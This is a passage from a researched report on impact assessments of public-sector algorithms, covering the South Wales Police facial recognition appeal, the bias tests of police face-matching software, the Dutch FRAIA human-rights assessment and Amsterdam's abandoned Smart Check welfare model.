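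South Wales Police wrote both the equality assessment and the data protection assessment. It completed the equality assessment, headed "Initial Assessment", in April 2017, a month before the trial began. The force identified no concerns in it that it thought it should investigate, and never wrote a second one. The data protection assessment described how the system worked and cited demonstrations of the technology as a way of involving the public.

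The High Court found both assessments adequate in September 2019. Bridges appealed on five grounds and won on three of them in August 2020.

### Privacy and data protection

The first ground concerned the legal basis for the cameras. A public body may interfere with someone's private life only under rules that limit its discretion. The judges found that the rules did not settle who could go on a watchlist or where the police could use the cameras. One of the force's documents allowed suspects, people wanted on a warrant, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The last group could include anyone who interested the police. The data protection assessment left that group out, so the force's own documents were inconsistent. On location, the assessment recorded only that the force had used the cameras at all types of event. The judges pointed out that this described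 past use and did not limit where officers could use the cameras.

Bridges lost on the second ground, proportionality. His lawyers wanted the judges to weigh the effect on everyone in the two crowds, but the Court of Appeal replied that the effect on each person was negligible and that the balance was not "a question of simple multiplication". It left open whether a challenge to a general policy would call for a wider view. Weighing the effect on each person separately suits a lawsuit about one man's rights better than a harm assessment, where the number of people affected matters a great deal. If cameras discourage people from joining protests, for example, the harm grows with the number who stay away.

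The third ground of appeal concerned the data protection assessment. The Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, joined the case and criticised the assessment heavily, in part because it did not address racial and gender bias. The judges held that this point and several others fell outside the ground of appeal, and they thought some of the remaining criticism unfair, since the assessment did mention the right to privacy and made clear that the cameras would scan large numbers of people. But they found that it wrongly concluded that the system respected that right. Because the police had too much discretion over whom to look for and where to use the cameras, the assessment had neither properly assessed the risks nor proposed measures against them.

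That is a demanding standard, given that the force had made an honest attempt and two High Court judges had shared its view of the law a year earlier. But an assessor without legal training could have found the gap by asking who decides which faces go on the watchlist and what would stop that person from adding anyone they liked.

The fourth ground, about a policy document that the police need for handling sensitive data, failed. Both deployments happened before the 2018 Act took effect, and the police had since revised the document in line with new guidance.

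### Whether anyone had checked for bias

The fifth ground concerned the equality duty. Bridges complained that the force had never tried to find out whether NeoFace was biased, although scientists had shown that some facial recognition systems make more mistakes about women and people from ethnic minorities. He did not claim that NeoFace itself was biased.

The High Court had seen no firm evidence that this particular software was biased. The Court of Appeal thought the High Court had this backwards, because the duty is meant to make public bodies look for such evidence. The High Court had also been reassured that an officer checked every alert. The appeal judges answered that people misidentify faces too, particularly those of strangers, which is why judges in criminal trials warn juries about it. In any case, the force could not learn anything about the software from an officer's check.

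The force did have figures from Dominic Edgell, a police constable who had reviewed 290 alerts from mid-2017 to June 2018 and found that 208 were false. Of the alerts for women, 82 per cent were false, compared with 66 per cent for men. He noted that many of the women's false alerts involved two people whose faces were especially easy to confuse with others. White north Europeans accounted for 98 per cent of the correct alerts and 98.5 per cent of the false ones. Edgell concluded that he had seen no bias.

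His figures couldn't show that, because he didn't know who had walked past without setting off an alert. About three of the 208 false alerts concerned people who were not white north Europeans. If such people made up 10 per cent of the passers-by, the software was much less likely to make a mistake about them than about white people. If they made up 0.5 per cent, it was about three times as likely to make one. Nobody knew which was closer to the truth, because the system had deleted the other faces to protect people's privacy. The judges accepted that the force could not recover this information, but held that it still had to test the software in some other way.

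### What NEC would not disclose

Developers train facial recognition software on a large collection of photographs, and the software may make more mistakes with people from groups that are poorly represented in it. Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University who gave evidence for Bridges, said the force could not rule out bias without knowing what was in that collection.

NEC refused to disclose the size, detailed make-up or sources of its training data, saying they were commercially sensitive. Paul Roberts, a manager at an NEC subsidiary, said the data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. Jain replied that this was not enough to establish that the software was unbiased.

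The judges declined to decide which expert was right. They said NEC's secrecy might be understandable but did not release the police from a duty they could not delegate. The force had obtained Roberts's statement only to defend itself in court and had never sought independent verification. Under this reasoning, a provider can keep its training data secret, but a public body that cannot examine the data has to find another reasonable way to check the software, such as an independent test of its results, and may have to buy a different product if it can't.

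### What a court can establish

The equality duty governs how a public body reaches a decision but leaves the decision to that body. Judges can therefore check the file to see whether anybody asked about bias, when they asked and how they sought an answer. In this case the file was nearly empty. Judges can also correct legal mistakes, as they did with the data protection assessment, but they can't work out from witness statements whether NeoFace confuses Black women with one another more often than it does white men. If the force had commissioned a serious test and considered the results carefully, it could have decided for itself how much weight to give them.

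The Court of Appeal declared, in wording the force had proposed, that the force's use of the cameras had been unlawful and that it had breached both duties. The court ordered nothing else. By August 2022 the cameras were back in Queen Street, this time accompanied by scientists.

### Testing live recognition

Those scientists came from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, funded their study of the software used by South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police. For the study, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), they sent people of known ethnicity, sex and age past the cameras, which avoided the problem that Edgell had been unable to solve.

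The laboratory recruited 405 volunteers aged 12 to 76, most of them from agencies for film extras and the rest from the police cadets. The volunteers mixed with the crowds at four police deployments in London and one in Cardiff, and scanned a barcode each time they passed. The scientists later ran the recordings through the software. To measure how often it recognised the volunteers, the scientists added them to a watchlist. To count false matches, they removed the volunteers and used a list of about 178,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. Real watchlists are far smaller, but false matches are so rare that a short list would have produced too few to study.

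The last three columns of the table show how many of the 98 Asian, 111 Black and 170 White volunteers the software wrongly matched to someone on the long list.

| Threshold | Volunteers recognised when on the list | False positive rate | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
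| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

At a threshold of 0.56, the software wrongly matched one in five of the Black volunteers, but fewer than one in 50 of the White volunteers. At 0.64 it made no false matches, so there was no bias to measure, but it missed a fifth of the people it was meant to find. Mansfield recommended a threshold of at least 0.60, the software's default, and classed the system as "equitable" at that setting because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Only six people were wrongly matched at 0.60, so this is weak evidence that the system treats groups equally. None of the six was White, although White volunteers made 45 per cent of the walks.

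The same rule applied to people whom the software should have recognised. At a threshold of 0.60, with slightly looser settings for detecting faces, it recognised Black women 83 per cent of the time and everyone else 90 per cent of the time. The probability of a gap that large arising by chance was 5.1 per cent, just above the 5 per cent cut-off, so this too counted as equitable. Failing to recognise someone can harm that person, because police watchlists include missing and vulnerable people as well as wanted people.

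The risk also depends on the length of the watchlist. At a threshold of 0.60, the laboratory estimated one false alert for every 6,000 passers-by with a list of 10,000 faces, about the most the Metropolitan Police had used, and one for every 60,000 with a list of 1,000, which is more typical of South Wales. The longer list would produce about six false alerts on the busiest day of the study, when some 38,000 people walked towards the cameras in Oxford Street. The laboratory also used still photographs to estimate the risk for each demographic group. With the longer list and a threshold of 0.56, a Black woman would face a false alert about once in 920 passes and a White man about once in 5,800. With the shorter list, the risk was below one in 30,000 for every group.

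The test had limits. All five days were sunny, the scientists photographed the volunteers for the watchlist around the time of the walks rather than years earlier, and they left out the officers who check alerts. It was still far better evidence than anything the force had put before the court, but it came five years after the first deployment.

### Searches of the police database

Police also use facial recognition after a crime to compare a picture, such as one from a security camera, with custody photographs. Forces across the country run about 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. The database uses different software, from Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the government published that December, tested this software with photographs of 401 of the same volunteers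 and a reference set of about 180,000 faces. The researchers ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the set and 3,914 for people who were not.

The false positive rate here is how often a search for someone not in the set returned at least one candidate. The thresholds cannot be compared with NeoFace's because each company's software has its own scale.

| Threshold | Searches that found the right person | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
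|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

How biased the software looks depends on the threshold and on whether the difference is measured as a ratio or a gap. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black people was more than 100 times that for White people. At 0.70 it was only about four times as high, but the gap had grown from 5.5 to 39 percentage points. Quoting only the ratio at 0.70 or the gap at 0.85 would therefore play down the bias. At 0.80, nearly all the false positives for Black people came from searches for women, which the average for all Black people does not show. Across all ethnic groups, the rate at that threshold was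 3.8 per cent for women and 1.5 per cent for men.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated the false positives, but the software then found 98 per cent of the Asian people it should have found, compared with 91 per cent of the White people and 87 per cent of the Black people. No threshold in the table makes both false positives and missed matches rare and equal across groups, so someone has to decide which error matters more.

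A false match in a database search harms someone whose custody photograph resembles the person in the picture and who may become a suspect. The National Physical Laboratory therefore also calculated who would be the top false candidate if the people searched for had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people under arrest. Black women made up 1 per cent of those arrests, but 9 per cent of the false candidates at a threshold of 0.70. White men were 69 per cent of the arrests and 29 per cent of the false candidates. The false-candidate shares come from a reference set with equal numbers from each group. The real database isn't balanced in this way, and it is about 100 times larger, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike.

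### The police, their critics and the inspectors

After the 2023 test, the two forces stressed in *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* that the live system showed no statistically significant difference between groups at some settings. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) read the same results as confirmation of significant race and sex bias that the police could merely choose to reduce. Both readings fit the table for live recognition. Big Brother Watch also objects to scanning people who are not suspected of anything, an objection that better accuracy would not address. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy welcomed the independent testing in *Greater public understanding and oversight still required* (2023) but wanted more oversight.

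The government's *Summary* (2025) of the database results acknowledged that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups. It did not give the threshold that the police use, but reported that the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches at that threshold. In the laboratory's figures, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of around 0.80 or below, where the differences between groups are large.

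The government's main defence was that a trained user and an investigating officer look at every possible match. The High Court had accepted this argument in 2019, but the appeal judges had not. The police also reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office bought a replacement algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The database had been using its current version of facial search since 2021, the year after the appeal judges said they hoped every force would check its software for bias.

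The inspectors reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the *Guardian*'s coverage, some investigators did not know that a match was a lead, not evidence, and some did too little to corroborate matches before acting on them. In a few cases officers relied on matches too heavily. Some users also searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several people. The officer's check probably prevents many mistakes, but it is less dependable than the government assumed in its defence, and the laboratory's tests did not measure it.

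### The law in late 2026

Six years after *Bridges*, Parliament had still not passed a law specifically on police facial recognition. On 4 November 2026, the government announced in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that it would introduce one. The law would allow the police to use the technology only where they believe wanted people could be present, which would largely answer the judges' question about where the technology could be used. It would also require independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules, which is a stronger remedy than Bridges obtained.

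The Home Office also described the replacement for the database software, which forces can introduce from 2027, as "without bias". A year earlier, it had claimed only that the new software showed no significant differences between groups at some settings. As the earlier tests show, such a result holds only while the police keep to those settings.

Police use of live facial recognition is growing, and the government is paying to triple the number of camera vans. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported that the Metropolitan Police planned to put cameras on lampposts and similar structures in the West End by the end of the year, after a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London. During the pilot, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and the police made 173 arrests. The force also reported that crime in the area was 10.5 per cent lower than a year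 earlier, but nobody can tell how much the cameras contributed without comparing a similar area that had none. Big Brother Watch wants the police to stop using the technology until Parliament has legislated, and cites a man whom the police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the planned law. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he reported that police forces differ in how they use live facial recognition. On 17 November he was still waiting for the bill to reach Parliament. He thought the government had left questions open, including how it would define necessity and proportionality, and who would decide whether a particular use of the technology is effective and acceptable.

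## The Dutch fundamental rights assessment: a moderated discussion

The Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch) is the Dutch government's method for getting officials to discuss questions about an AI system with one another and a moderator. The judges in the South Wales case faulted the police partly for never trying to answer such a question.

### Childcare benefits and SyRI

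Two affairs form the background to the FRAIA. For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents who received childcare benefits as fraudsters, often because of small mistakes in their paperwork, and demanded the money back. It chose whom to check partly with a risk-scoring program that counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Many families fell deep into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

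The other affair concerned SyRI (System Risk Indication), which combined data from several public bodies to flag possible welfare fraud. The authorities used it only in poor neighbourhoods. In 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that it violated the right to private life, the same right that Edward Bridges relied on in Cardiff. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains that the judges found no fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy, and criticised the lack of transparency.

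The Ministry of the Interior commissioned Utrecht University to develop the FRAIA in 2020 and 2021. According to *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024), the university first tried it out with four public bodies, including the tax authority.

### Who sits at the table

The English edition, *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations, 2022), has 99 pages and lists 16 roles. A legal adviser, the project leader and someone who knows the field of work take part in the whole discussion, while others, such as the security chief or the communications specialist, join only for the parts that concern them. Including a citizen panel or an interest group is optional.

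The moderator introduces each question, explains unfamiliar terms, keeps time and makes sure everyone speaks. In the sessions that Straatman and colleagues describe, a minute-taker typed the answers into the document, where the group could see and correct them, and the discussion moved on when everyone agreed. The moderator should have no stake in the project, because an outsider finds it easier to ask a basic question about something the team takes for granted or to end an unproductive argument. Seeking agreement can leave a lone objection out of the document unless somebody insists on recording it.

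### An invented example in four parts

Suppose a Dutch town receives about 1,000 reports a year from landlords and energy companies about households that are behind on their payments. Its debt counsellors can visit only 200 of these households. The town wants to buy software that predicts which households will lose their home or their heating within a year, so that the counsellors can visit those first.

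In Part 1 of the FRAIA, which covers the purpose, the team writes down the problem, the goal, the public values at stake, the legal basis and who is responsible for what. In the example, the lawyer finds a legal basis for using payment arrears but none for adding police reports, so the team leaves them out. Under the 2022 text, the town can't use an algorithm that affects fundamental rights without an adequate legal basis, or one for which it can't assign responsibility. The team also has to consider how the town could later stop using the software.

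Part 2 deals with the data and the design. The supplier trained the software on households that had accepted help before. A counsellor points out that people who speak little Dutch rarely answered the town's letters, so the training data contain few of them. The team then looks at accuracy and alternatives. In last year's records, 150 of the 1,000 households got into serious trouble. The software would have put 90 of them among the 200 to visit. Choosing the 200 households with the largest debts would have found 80.

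Part 3 is about what people do with the output. Counsellors can skip an address on the list, and households can turn them away. But the moderator asks who else will see the ranking and learns that the town's fraud investigators have requested a copy.

In part 4, the team lists the rights that the software could harm, here privacy and equal treatment, and any that it could protect. The lawyer checks whether legislation or earlier court rulings already settle the matter. If they don't, the team does the weighing itself. In the version now in use, by Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026), *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, it works like this:

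1. The team rates the infringement as light, medium or serious, depending on how important the affected aspect of the right is and how far the software restricts it. An unwanted visit from a counsellor is probably light. A ranking of people in debt that fraud investigators can use is much worse.
2. It considers whether the software is effective enough to justify an infringement of that severity. Ten more households found might justify a light one but hardly a serious one.
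3. It looks for less harmful ways to reach the goal. The town could start with the largest debts, or keep the software and refuse the investigators access.

If the team finds at step 2 or 3 that using the software would be unreasonable, it has to rethink the project. Otherwise it weighs all the interests together, including costs, and writes advice for the politician or senior official who decides. Gerards and colleagues concede that nobody can do this entirely rationally, because privacy, efficiency and environmental damage have no common unit. Two aldermen might disagree about whether to buy the software for the sake of ten households. Unlike Canada's questionnaire, which would give the project a score, a FRAIA produces only written reasons, so its value depends on how good they are.

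### Fifteen pilots

In 2023 the ministry had Utrecht University and the Rijks ICT Gilde, a pool of government technology specialists, guide public bodies through the FRAIA. The pilots were meant to promote the tool and collect feedback on it. At first the organisers invited only municipalities, but too few applied. They then opened the pilots to other organisations but still struggled to fill the places. Some of those they approached had never heard of the FRAIA, some had no suitable project or no support from colleagues, and several were too short of staff to take part before 2024.

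Eight of the fifteen projects took place in municipalities, two of them in The Hague. The others involved the tax authority, the military police, the Education Inspectorate, the agency Logius (on electronic identification), two provinces and the Open State Foundation, a civil society organisation. The foundation's project was unfinished when the report came out in June 2024. The subjects ranged from welfare and public order to nature protection.

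Almost all the organisations brought an algorithm they had already built or were already using. The pilots therefore provide little evidence about how the FRAIA works before deployment, which is when it is mainly meant to be used. Straatman and colleagues observe that the same discussion can guide a project at the start and, near the end, inform the decision whether to go ahead. Once the software exists, though, the group spends part of its time on questions that the developers answered weeks or months earlier.

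The standard format took five hours, usually spread over three days. Two two-hour sessions covered the first three parts, and a final hour covered part 4, the weighing of fundamental rights. Participants often found part 4 complicated, so the moderators sometimes prepared it for them. Five hours was enough for many projects, and some finished early, but several needed more time. The organisers recommend leaving one to two weeks between sessions. Participants had no time to reflect when sessions were on consecutive days, and after a gap of more than a month they had forgotten what they had discussed.

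The two organisers disagreed about how deep the sessions needed to go. The Gilde's staff felt that there was often only time to discuss data quality or performance in the abstract. Utrecht thought that further investigation was up to the participating organisation and that the sessions could prompt it. The Gilde warned applicants in its intake form that they would not complete "a full, in-depth FRAIA" during the pilot and would receive neither a certificate nor a ruling on their algorithm.

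Between three and twenty people attended each session. In the larger groups, a few people did most of the talking, and those who didn't know the project slowed the discussion by arguing about terminology. One participant had been told to come and did not understand why. Some small groups had nobody to challenge the answers, because the organisation had sent only the people who could answer the questions. The report suggests four to eight people.

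Some organisations brought in the outside developers of their software, who were particularly helpful with the technical questions. The developers called the sessions instructive but very time-consuming, and several said they would have to charge the client for the extra hours. One also described a catch-22 that is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, since early in a project nobody can answer many of the questions properly.

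### What participants said

According to the report, sceptics were "always positively surprised", and the Government of the Netherlands' *FRAIA in Action* (2024), an interview with two of its authors, has a similar headline. Participants liked hearing how colleagues in other roles had made their choices, and said they better understood why fundamental rights mattered. One organisation said the FRAIA had revealed problems that needed action, some of them outside the project.

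Participants also complained that some questions were unclear or irrelevant and that nobody knew when an answer was good enough. Organisations had trouble working out whether a technology counted as an algorithm. All of them wanted a quick scan to show which projects needed the full assessment, and participants thought it unworkable to complete one for every algorithm that might be high-risk. Most found that the assessment overlapped with the data protection impact assessment, the procedure that South Wales Police got wrong.

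That overlap can also cause friction between departments. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), an interview study of privacy professionals, quotes one who feared that assessing fundamental rights would mean "invading some other team's scope". Interviewees were particularly concerned that risks to human rights are hard to measure, and a discussion does not remove that difficulty.

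### One entry for "Citizen"

Straatman and colleagues list the roles of everyone who attended the pilots, leaving out duplicates. The 51 entries include a chief information officer, a contract manager, an environmental director and several kinds of privacy adviser. One entry is "Citizen", but they do not explain who this was, which project it concerned or what the person contributed. More than one citizen may have attended, since the list omits duplicates, but there is no sign that affected people regularly took part. Some organisations had asked the organisers what a citizens' panel would add.

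In the invented town, someone who had been in debt could have told the team that people in debt often stop answering the door. The first version of the FRAIA urges officials to consider the citizen's perspective even if no citizen takes part, but they can easily miss what they have never experienced.

### How much the praise is worth

The organisations had volunteered, so they already had some interest in the method. The report acknowledges that this may have skewed the feedback, and that organisations with very risky or controversial algorithms were less likely to volunteer. In a few cases only the person who had signed up was enthusiastic, which gives limited evidence of how reluctant organisations might react.

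The evaluators were not independent either. They had run the sessions themselves, and Iris Muis, who co-wrote the report, also helped write the FRAIA. Their questionnaire asked participants for "the nicest aspect" as well as for what could have gone better. Muis, Kamphorst and Straatman also draw on fifteen FRAIA projects in *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* (2025), but two of them worked on the pilot report, so the article is not an outside check. The report includes many criticisms, and these are more convincing than the praise because they come from people who were inclined to like the tool.

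A bigger gap is that nobody measured whether the discussions made any algorithm less harmful. The questionnaire covered what organisations would do with the results, but not what they had done. Utrecht usually did not see the completed documents. The closest thing to evidence of an effect is a remark that in some pilots the group found no infringement of fundamental rights but did find ethical problems serious enough to raise with the people in charge. The report does not describe what those people then did. A return visit a year later could have shown, at little expense, which action points the organisations had carried out.

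### Avola: a closer look at one assessment

A later study, *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), examined a completed FRAIA. Researchers at Delft University of Technology studied Avola, a program that helps caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch municipality decide who is eligible for welfare. Avola applies rules that people have written to reflect the law and does not learn from data. The caseworker has the final say. The municipality classes Avola as high-risk.

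The researchers interviewed four municipal employees, three who worked on algorithm governance and the manager responsible for Avola. They also held workshops that included two employees of municipal ombudsmen, who mediate between residents and the authorities, and two people from civil society organisations. This is a small study of one system, but the researchers had the actual document, which is missing from the pilot report's account.

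De Troya and colleagues found no evidence in the FRAIA that Avola violated fundamental rights. But when answering the question about how often the algorithm was wrong, the municipality wrote that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them, and it did not track error rates. The document also mentioned "legal tests" before deployment without describing them. Citing a staff member they interviewed, De Troya and colleagues attribute the vague answers to a lack of expertise or resources. They note that the supplier may well have tested the program properly, even though the form does not include the results.

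The paper does not list everyone who took part in the assessment, but it reports that the municipality lacked the capacity to involve residents or civil society organisations. The outsiders in the workshops soon asked who had taken part, when the assessment had taken place and whether it still applied to the current version of the software. They also helped the researchers work out how Avola could do harm. For example, Avola might recommend refusing an applicant because an official database held out-of-date information about them, and a caseworker might accept the recommendation because the program "simply implements the law". If the municipality dealt with each complaint separately and did not count errors, nobody would notice a pattern. This scenario is hypothetical, but a welfare office could realistically turn away someone who is entitled to money by applying a correct rule to wrong information.

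It is unknown whether the FRAIA changed anything. The discussion evidently led officials to record at least one serious weakness, since the researchers' interview questions refer to gaps noted in the FRAIA, including missing tools for evaluating and auditing the algorithm. The researchers asked whether the municipality had acted on the findings and why it had deployed Avola despite the gaps, but the published paper does not report the answers.

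### Recommended but not compulsory

Utrecht University's *Dutch House of Representatives endorses mandatory use of Human Rights and Algorithms* describes a 2022 motion to make the assessment compulsory, which the House adopted against the background of the childcare benefits scandal. Under another motion, the results would appear in the Algorithm Register, the national list of government algorithms. The cabinet replied that all new high-risk algorithms developed by the government must undergo some form of human rights assessment, and that organisations can publish the results.

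This did not make the FRAIA a legal duty. The responsible ministry recommended it in a statement to parliament, published by the official gazette service, Officiële Bekendmakingen. The ministry also allowed "a comparable instrument", encouraged publication and was still exploring a more binding rule for certain algorithms. EU law will require a fundamental rights assessment for many high-risk systems, but the deadline has moved to December 2027, according to Galdón-Clavell (2026) in *Applied and Filtered*.

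The second version of the FRAIA appeared in February 2026. Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026), an official notice, attributes the revision to users' feedback and the EU rules. Several of the changes match complaints from the pilots. The main document is now 52 pages long, with the explanations in a separate guide, and it includes the list of action points that participants had wanted. The FRAIA still takes about five hours, but a lawyer now researches the affected rights between sessions. In the new closing part, the official or politician in charge must consciously accept or reject each remaining risk.

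A project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer must take part. Gerards and colleagues call it crucial to include other roles too, and recommend four to seven people in total. The team must answer whether affected people have a say and whether it actively involves them, but it can continue the assessment if the answer is "no". The new version also acknowledges that an office using generative AI from an outside supplier usually can't find out what data the model learned from or what biases it has, and that a general-purpose model may have no single clear purpose to assess.

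### A conversation or a record

People who value the FRAIA chiefly as a means of reflection worry about it becoming a test. Straatman and colleagues say that it "does not test; it facilitates", and warn that organisations could treat it as a "checkbox" and write whatever answers will get their algorithm approved. In their view, a finding of disproportionate harm is a reason to change or stop a project, but a favourable result is not permission to go ahead, and the document is not enough to prove that an algorithm meets any standard. There is also a good argument for some privacy, because an official may be readier to admit a doubt to six colleagues than in a document that a journalist will read.

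Those who want a record that outsiders can check start from the experience of people affected by the system's decisions. Avola's entry in the municipal register reads "FRAIA: Yes". De Troya and colleagues argue that this may give the public a false sense of security, since it doesn't show who took part or what they found. Anyone who wants more has to file a freedom of information request, which is a heavy burden for someone whose welfare application has just been rejected. Even the full document would not help an ombudsman or a lawyer much if it contained no error rates.

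Even a box-ticking exercise can do some good. De Troya and colleagues cite research by Esther Nieuwenhuizen, who found that having to fill in a register can make organisations take stock of their algorithms and the risks. From the start, the FRAIA was also meant to leave a record. According to the 2022 text, the completed document can be used to account for the decision. Some pilot organisations wanted to use it that way but found it too long.

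A municipality could serve both aims by keeping the discussion private and publishing a short account of it. The account would give the date, the software version, the roles present, the rights affected, the measured error rates, the remaining risks, and the name of the person who accepted those risks. The closing part of the assessment's 2026 version already produces some of this information. Publishing it would let readers see if the answer about errors was empty, without revealing who had raised which doubts.

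The error rates would still have to come from outside the FRAIA. A FRAIA would have raised the question of bias with South Wales Police, but the force could have recorded Constable Edgell's conclusion and done nothing more. Since July 2026, Digital Government reports, Dutch organisations have had a technical agreement, NTA 8047, with practical steps for managing bias and discrimination in profiling algorithms. A team that uses it can bring test results to the discussion. Amsterdam had already gone further before then by testing its own welfare model on real applications.

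## Amsterdam's welfare model: a pilot that ended the project

Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) was a model for selecting welfare applications for closer review. Amsterdam began designing it in 2019, ran it on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023 and then abandoned it. The city had already completed a FRAIA and several other assessments.

Outsiders know an unusual amount about the project. In January 2023 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked the city for its code and documents, and the city handed them over at once. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters wrote tests that officials ran on the real data, sending back only totals. The reporters worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and the results appeared in June 2025. This method depends on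 trusting the city's figures. The reporters saw no sign of tampering, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

### What the model was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to the enforcement department. Investigators there may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or turn up at their home, and payment may be delayed. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city adviser's figures in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review story republished by the Pulitzer Center.

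The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find problems in a larger share of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer and More Efficient* (2025) reports that the stated aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. An internal document projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

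Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model, sets out the procedure:

1. The model received 15 pieces of information about each application, concerning such things as earlier benefits, income, assets and housing.
2. It flagged the application as worth investigating or let it pass.
3. An enforcement officer checked whether a flagged application really deserved an investigation.
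4. If it did, a second officer investigated and gave advice.
5. An employee of another department made the final decision.

Staff could also send on an application that the model had not flagged.

The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds these up to give a risk score. An official can see, for instance, how much the number of addresses on file changed someone's score. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal a person's ethnic background.

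The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose lab the city consulted, warned that the model would learn any prejudice in the investigators' past work. The city also admitted that its staff had some latitude in deciding which of these cases counted as "investigation-worthy".

The second difficulty was that people under investigation are not typical applicants. Staff had labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Suppose a pattern in the paperwork is twice as common in applications that deserve an investigation as in those that don't. If half of all applications deserve one, an application with this pattern has a 67 per cent chance of deserving it. If only 7 per cent do, the chance is 13 per cent. A model trained on the investigated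 cases will therefore give typical applicants scores that are much too high.

### Approval from the experts, refusal from the council

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council was an advisory body of up to 15 people, including welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups.

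City staff presented the model to the council in late 2021, explained the data, the inputs and their analysis of bias, and answered questions. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the city's own account of the consultation, lists the council's objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of risk, and disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a small number of irregular applications. It also thought there was too little transparency about the city's algorithms and too little democratic control over them.

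In its letter, the council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3 per cent. The model was meant to find a larger share than this, since honest mistakes can also lead to an overpayment and a debt. But nearly everyone whose data it would process had done nothing wrong.

The developers removed age and some other inputs but continued the project, and the council ended its involvement. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the whole council would never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. Anke van der Vliet, a council member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, said everyone had been against it from the start. Both accounts suggest that the council could influence the model's design but not whether the city built it. The city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam is more favorable, crediting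 the council with a "crucial role" in the development phase.

Amsterdam still involved affected people more than the earlier cases did. Canada awards points for consultation but does not require it, and most of the Dutch discussions took place without affected people. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council saw the inputs while the developers could still change them, and found a problem that remained despite the experts' approval.

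### Four measures of fairness

To test the model for bias, the city first had to decide what would count as bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the published methodology, shows how much depends on the choice. These are the results of the first version of the model for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
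|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group that it flagged wrongly (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but Dutch applicants on the last, because a larger share of its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong.

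The measures disagree because the groups differ in the share of people who, in the judgement of the city's staff, deserved an investigation. The figures imply that this share was 47 per cent among the Dutch applicants in these data and 60 per cent among the others. If the staff's judgements were biased, part of that difference may not be real.

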